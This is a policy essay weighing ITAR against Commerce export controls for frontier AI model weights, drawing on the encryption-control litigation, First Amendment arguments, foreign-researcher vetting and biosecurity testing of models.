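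Winning that argument could be awkward for the government. A developer that needed a license for every foreign user would have to check everyone's identity or turn the model off. Anthropic faced that problem in June and had no time to build such checks. The State Department could give a developer months to prepare, but hundreds of millions of people would still have to prove their nationality to use a product that mostly helps with ordinary work.

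### Firmness against flexibility

The main argument for ITAR is that its controls are harder to undo. The policy of denying licenses for China is backed by a 1990 statute that suspends munitions exports unless the President reports to Congress that an exception is in the national interest. Removing an item from the list also requires notice to Congress. Commerce, by contrast, abandoned the Diffusion Rule with an announcement, and the administration cut allies off from Mythos but was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, found the combination "baffling." Someone who fears that a president will trade away access to frontier models in a negotiation with Beijing has a good reason to want the models on the Munitions List.

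But this firmness would protect closed weights less than it might seem. Their developers have strong commercial reasons not to send them to China, so State would have few applications to deny. Theft is the more likely danger, and denying licenses would not prevent it. The most useful part of the Diffusion Rule may have been its security conditions, which a company had to meet before it could hold weights abroad without a license. State could attach similar conditions to its licenses, but the Munitions List would not give it any more expertise in computer security.

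The case for the EAR begins with the Export Control Reform Act, which directs Commerce to focus on technologies that could pose a serious threat and to keep evaluating how its controls affect American technological leadership. That evaluation includes whether comparable technology is available from foreign sources. If a customer in Brazil can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good, refusing to license the American one costs an American company a sale and denies the customer very little. The Diffusion Rule accounted for this in the entry itself by exempting models weaker than the best open-weight one. An ITAR entry would keep covering the same models after a foreign competitor caught up.

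The choice between Commerce's controls and a listing would also affect allied governments. Some were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when the June order cut them off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight." A listing would at least be public and predictable. But most allies would need a license to get the weights for as long as the listing lasted, which would give them one more reason to buy or build something else.

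Commerce's flexibility looks less attractive after June, when it produced a private letter with no stated standard, but Commerce has better tools. Mayer Brown suggests a published entry in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the regular list, once the government has identified the technical features that worry it. The entry would apply to every developer whose model had those features, and it could keep the Diffusion Rule's exceptions for foreign staff and close allies. It would meet most of the objections to singling out Anthropic without making every frontier laboratory register as an arms manufacturer. Commerce would still need legislation or a favorable court ruling before it could safely apply the entry to a prompt.

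## Encryption on the Munitions List, and what a listing would do to open research

The State Department has put widely useful software on the Munitions List before. Until the end of 1996, it licensed most encryption software as a munition, although banks and ordinary computer users wanted it as much as armies did. Encryption spread abroad anyway, and a federal judge found the licensing rules unconstitutional. That history is a good guide to the trouble State would have with published research, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen to a model whose weights the developer does not release.

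### Encryption as a munition

The State Department's 1992 regulations listed encryption under "Auxiliary Military Equipment." The entry covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information," with exceptions for cash machines, copy protection and antivirus programs, among others. Designations were supposed to depend on whether an article was "inherently military in character." Email encryption was on the list anyway, so general statements of policy would probably do little to keep a frontier developer's models off it.

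In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon appeared on the internet and reached other countries. US Customs opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether this was an unlicensed export of a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone, and no court ever decided whether putting PGP online had been an export. By the time the investigation ended, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

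Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He asked the State Department for permission before publishing them and was told that he needed a license. He sued in 1995, arguing that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. In December she held that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking.

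President Clinton had already signed Executive Order 13026 on November 15, 1996. The order transferred civilian encryption to the Commerce Department and left encryption designed for military use on the Munitions List. Commerce's new rules still required a license to post encryption source code online, though not to print it in a book. Clinton justified the continued controls by what encryption software does rather than the information it contains, and determined that exports could harm national security even when foreigners sold comparable products.

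Judge Patel struck down those rules too, in 1997, and a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with her in 1999. The Ninth Circuit then voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, before any rehearing, Commerce let people post publicly available encryption source code as long as they notified the government. A judge dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003.

The litigation therefore settled less than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit's opinion is not binding. Mark and Scher read it as denying protection to object code, but the panel expressly left that question open because Bernstein's case concerned source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts weighing the government's interest in regulating it should also consider what the code can do. A year later, in *Universal City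 Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The claim that code is speech has decent legal support, but it does not determine whether the government may require a developer to get a license for a particular file.

Commercial satellites offer some evidence of how a listing affects sales. They came under State's control in 1999, and most returned to Commerce in 2014. American manufacturers blamed the listing for lost sales and could point to Thales Alenia Space, a European competitor that advertised a satellite free of ITAR-controlled parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. But demand for satellites also slumped after the dot-com crash, and the American manufacturer Space Systems/Loral won many orders while the ITAR still applied. The listing probably reduced American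 sales, though it is hard to say by how much. Kausner (2026), in *Regulatory Friendly Fire*, reports a similar problem now: allies are wary of the ITAR "taint," the compliance burden of building American technology into their own systems. Kausner is an executive at the arms maker Anduril and acknowledges a commercial stake in loosening the rules. Still, the worry is stronger for AI, since companies can usually change AI suppliers much faster than satellite suppliers.

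### What is different about model weights

Encryption controls were weak partly because a competent programmer in any country could read a published algorithm and write a new program from it. Training a frontier model also takes chips, data and money, which nobody gets from reading papers. When the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can also cut off access, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. Zimmermann could never have recalled PGP. A control on closed weights could therefore keep a particular model out of foreign hands, unless someone steals it.

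How much a listing would achieve depends on how soon someone else trains a comparable model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released its weights on July 27. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put the model within one generation of the American frontier. A Munitions List entry would not give the State Department authority over a model that a Chinese company trained in China.

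According to an essay in Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the June directive and marketed it on borderless access. This is only weak evidence that controls drive customers away, since Z.ai must have built the model before the directive and advertising doesn't show that customers switched. But the marketing suggests that competitors expect customers to care about access restrictions.

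A defender of controls can reply that a one-generation delay matters. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a delay of several months gives companies time to fix them before attackers get an equivalent model. This argument is sensible, but it supports a temporary control, and items tend to stay on the Munitions List for years.

Publishing the weights removes most of the advantage over encryption. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The most promising is probably just before release, when the developer still has the only copy. Afterward, the government could restrict the chips that large models need, or the cloud companies that rent them out. This would hinder a small group without much hardware more than it would a foreign government. It does not require listing the model, because Commerce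 already licenses the chips.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues for acting before release, because mandatory safety reviews can't be enforced unless the government can ban the models that fail, including open-weight ones. The usual objection, which the article quotes from the reporter Tony Peng, is that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. This objection is persuasive for foreign models and weights that are already online, but much less so for unreleased American models. Few American companies can train a frontier model, the government knows who they are, and they have a lot to lose by ignoring a license requirement.

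Such a review need not be an export control. An essay in Just Security calls export controls on open models porous and likely to disrupt innovation, and proposes choosing how to release each model according to its risks. That makes sense because anyone can download a freely available model, whether a student in Ohio or a military laboratory in Wuhan, so a developer cannot publish one that is too dangerous for the laboratory to have.

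### Publishing papers and weights

A listing would not make all AI research subject to a license. The 1992 definition of technical data would have covered much machine-learning research because it included information that "advances the state of the art" of anything on the list, but the current definition omits that phrase. A paper about training small models would usually not need a license, but a paper explaining how a company trained a listed model might.

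A listing would also affect researchers differently depending on where they work. The ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research covers basic and applied work at accredited American universities if researchers ordinarily publish and share the results. A university can lose the exclusion by accepting restrictions on publication, for example by giving a corporate sponsor a veto. If a university professor and an engineer at an AI company independently wrote the same paper about a listed model, the professor could probably publish it, but the engineer might need State's approval. Commerce's version of the exclusion doesn't require the work to take place at a university.

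The engineer could not safely solve the problem by posting the paper and then calling it public. State has long maintained that people need authorization before putting controlled technical data in the public domain. It enforced this in 2013 against Defense Distributed, a Texas group that had posted files for 3D-printing guns. In 2016 a federal appeals court declined to block State while the case continued, but it did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

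The public domain exclusion is even less reliable for weights, because the State Department could argue that a listed model is itself a defense article and that the exclusion covers only information about such articles. Losing the exclusion would affect even universities that cannot afford to train a frontier model, since academics who study how models work often need the weights. If American companies could not release theirs, these academics would probably use Chinese ones.

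Commerce could restrict publication as well. When it took over most civilian firearms from State in 2020, it wrote an exception to its rule on published information, so that posting certain gun-printing files online still requires a license. It could write a similar exception for the weights of the most dangerous models without restricting papers. A government mainly worried about open weights would do better with such a rule than with an ITAR listing, which also affects papers and training notes.

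### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that backed Bernstein's suit, argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. It opposes limits on publishing unclassified software and considers export controls especially prone to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. Its example is the June directive, which also deprived defenders of a tool for finding flaws. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

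The usual reply is that weights are not much like Bernstein's code. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write and discuss them in readable languages. They think it likely does not protect the weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody discusses individually. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, agrees that weights function primarily as instructions to a machine.

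One essay in Lawfare contends that language models are models of expressive activity, and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. If courts accepted that claim, they would apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to meet. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* answers that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not a message from one human to another, since its developers may well disagree with it, but it grants that weights and outputs have some First Amendment dimension.

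Mark and Scher have the better argument about the weights file. A developer that sends a foreign company several hundred gigabytes of numbers is mostly delivering a working product. Their argument is weaker when a control stops Americans from using a model, as the June directive did in practice. People use models to write and to learn, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to create. They also note that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive speech, even from foreign propagandists.

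Research papers have the strongest protection. Mark and Scher consider a ban on publishing AI research a "classic" prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government might meet that standard for instructions that let anyone remove a dangerous model's safeguards, but it would struggle to do so for a paper on more efficient training, even if the method would eventually help China's military. Mark and Scher acknowledge that corporate research may get less protection than university research.

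They are more optimistic about requiring a license to release a model. They class this as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts are likely to permit if the procedure is fair. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt judicial review. The ITAR fall short of this standard, because the AECA limits judicial review and the State Department does not have to defend each refusal in court. Judge Patel objected to much the same defects in 1996.

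*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections built in, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Following *Freedman*, these might include published criteria, a short deadline and a right to go before a judge. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, and a license requirement can stay in force during a brief review. These measures respond to two objections security officials could raise, that a hearing would expose secrets and that a dangerous model could be released before the case was decided. Congress would probably have to write the protections into law, since State cannot repeal the AECA's limits on judicial review.

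### Foreign researchers

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The article proposes keeping these researchers at work through technology control plans and vetting based on what each person can access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and government watchlists. Someone testing an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons would face questions about travel, business ties and contacts in countries of concern. The few people able to copy the raw weights or disable safeguards would face vetting closer to that for a security clearance.

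Laboratories would also have to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. An ordinary defense contractor can track who opens a controlled file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

Under California law, an employer that hires an outside investigator to vet a candidate generally has to tell the candidate about the inquiry and offer a copy of the report, which is awkward if the report concerns suspected ties to a foreign intelligence service. A June 2026 national security memorandum directs agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including with personnel vetting. If the government did the vetting, it could keep the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation.

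All of this works much better if the model is not on the Munitions List. Just Security assumes that only some of a model's answers are controlled, so a laboratory can keep a Chinese engineer away from weapons tests and let that engineer do everything else. If the weights were a defense article, State's policy of denial would bar the engineer from access to them, however thorough the vetting. Section 126.18 of the ITAR contains an exemption based on screening employees for foreign contacts, but it is for foreign companies that already have approval to receive an item, so an American laboratory could not use it for its own staff.

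The security case for strict limits is that one employee with access to the weights could do more damage than thousands of customers. A foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives, and the theft of a model can't be undone. These risks justify very tight limits on access to the weights, including for American citizens, who could also steal them. The risks are a weaker reason to exclude a researcher who never works with the weights.

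### Testing models for biological risks

Export rules may already be hindering safety work. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the experts best qualified to run these tests are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the prompts, answers and reports from these tests can be controlled information. If an American tester shows a British colleague in San Francisco a protocol that reveals how to weaponize anthrax, that could be an export under the ITAR.

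Commerce's rules allow many transfers of biological technology without a license if they go to nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperates against chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude biological agents. Authorization can take a month or more, while competing laboratories try to finish their tests in weeks. A company can therefore delay its product, test with Americans only or risk breaking the law.

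OpenAI made a similar complaint to the White House in October 2025 and asked for a general authorization to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company has an obvious interest in fewer licenses, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify any test that a laboratory abandoned for this reason, so the size of the problem is uncertain. State can also approve repeated transfers to named people over several years, which would help a laboratory that uses the same experts each time. The controls also have a benefit, because developers that might be liable when a public model gives controlled information to a foreigner have a reason to find out beforehand what controlled information the model can reveal.

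Listing the model would make the testing problem worse. A foreign tester can now examine a model's weights freely as long as the testing reveals no controlled information. After a listing, receiving the weights would require approval, even to test whether the model flatters its users. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an ITAR exemption for approved organizations that test for biological risks, limited to people from low-risk countries, with record-keeping and audits. The State Department could include a broader exemption, covering all safety tests, in the rule that lists the models, as it did for civil users when it listed underwater drones.
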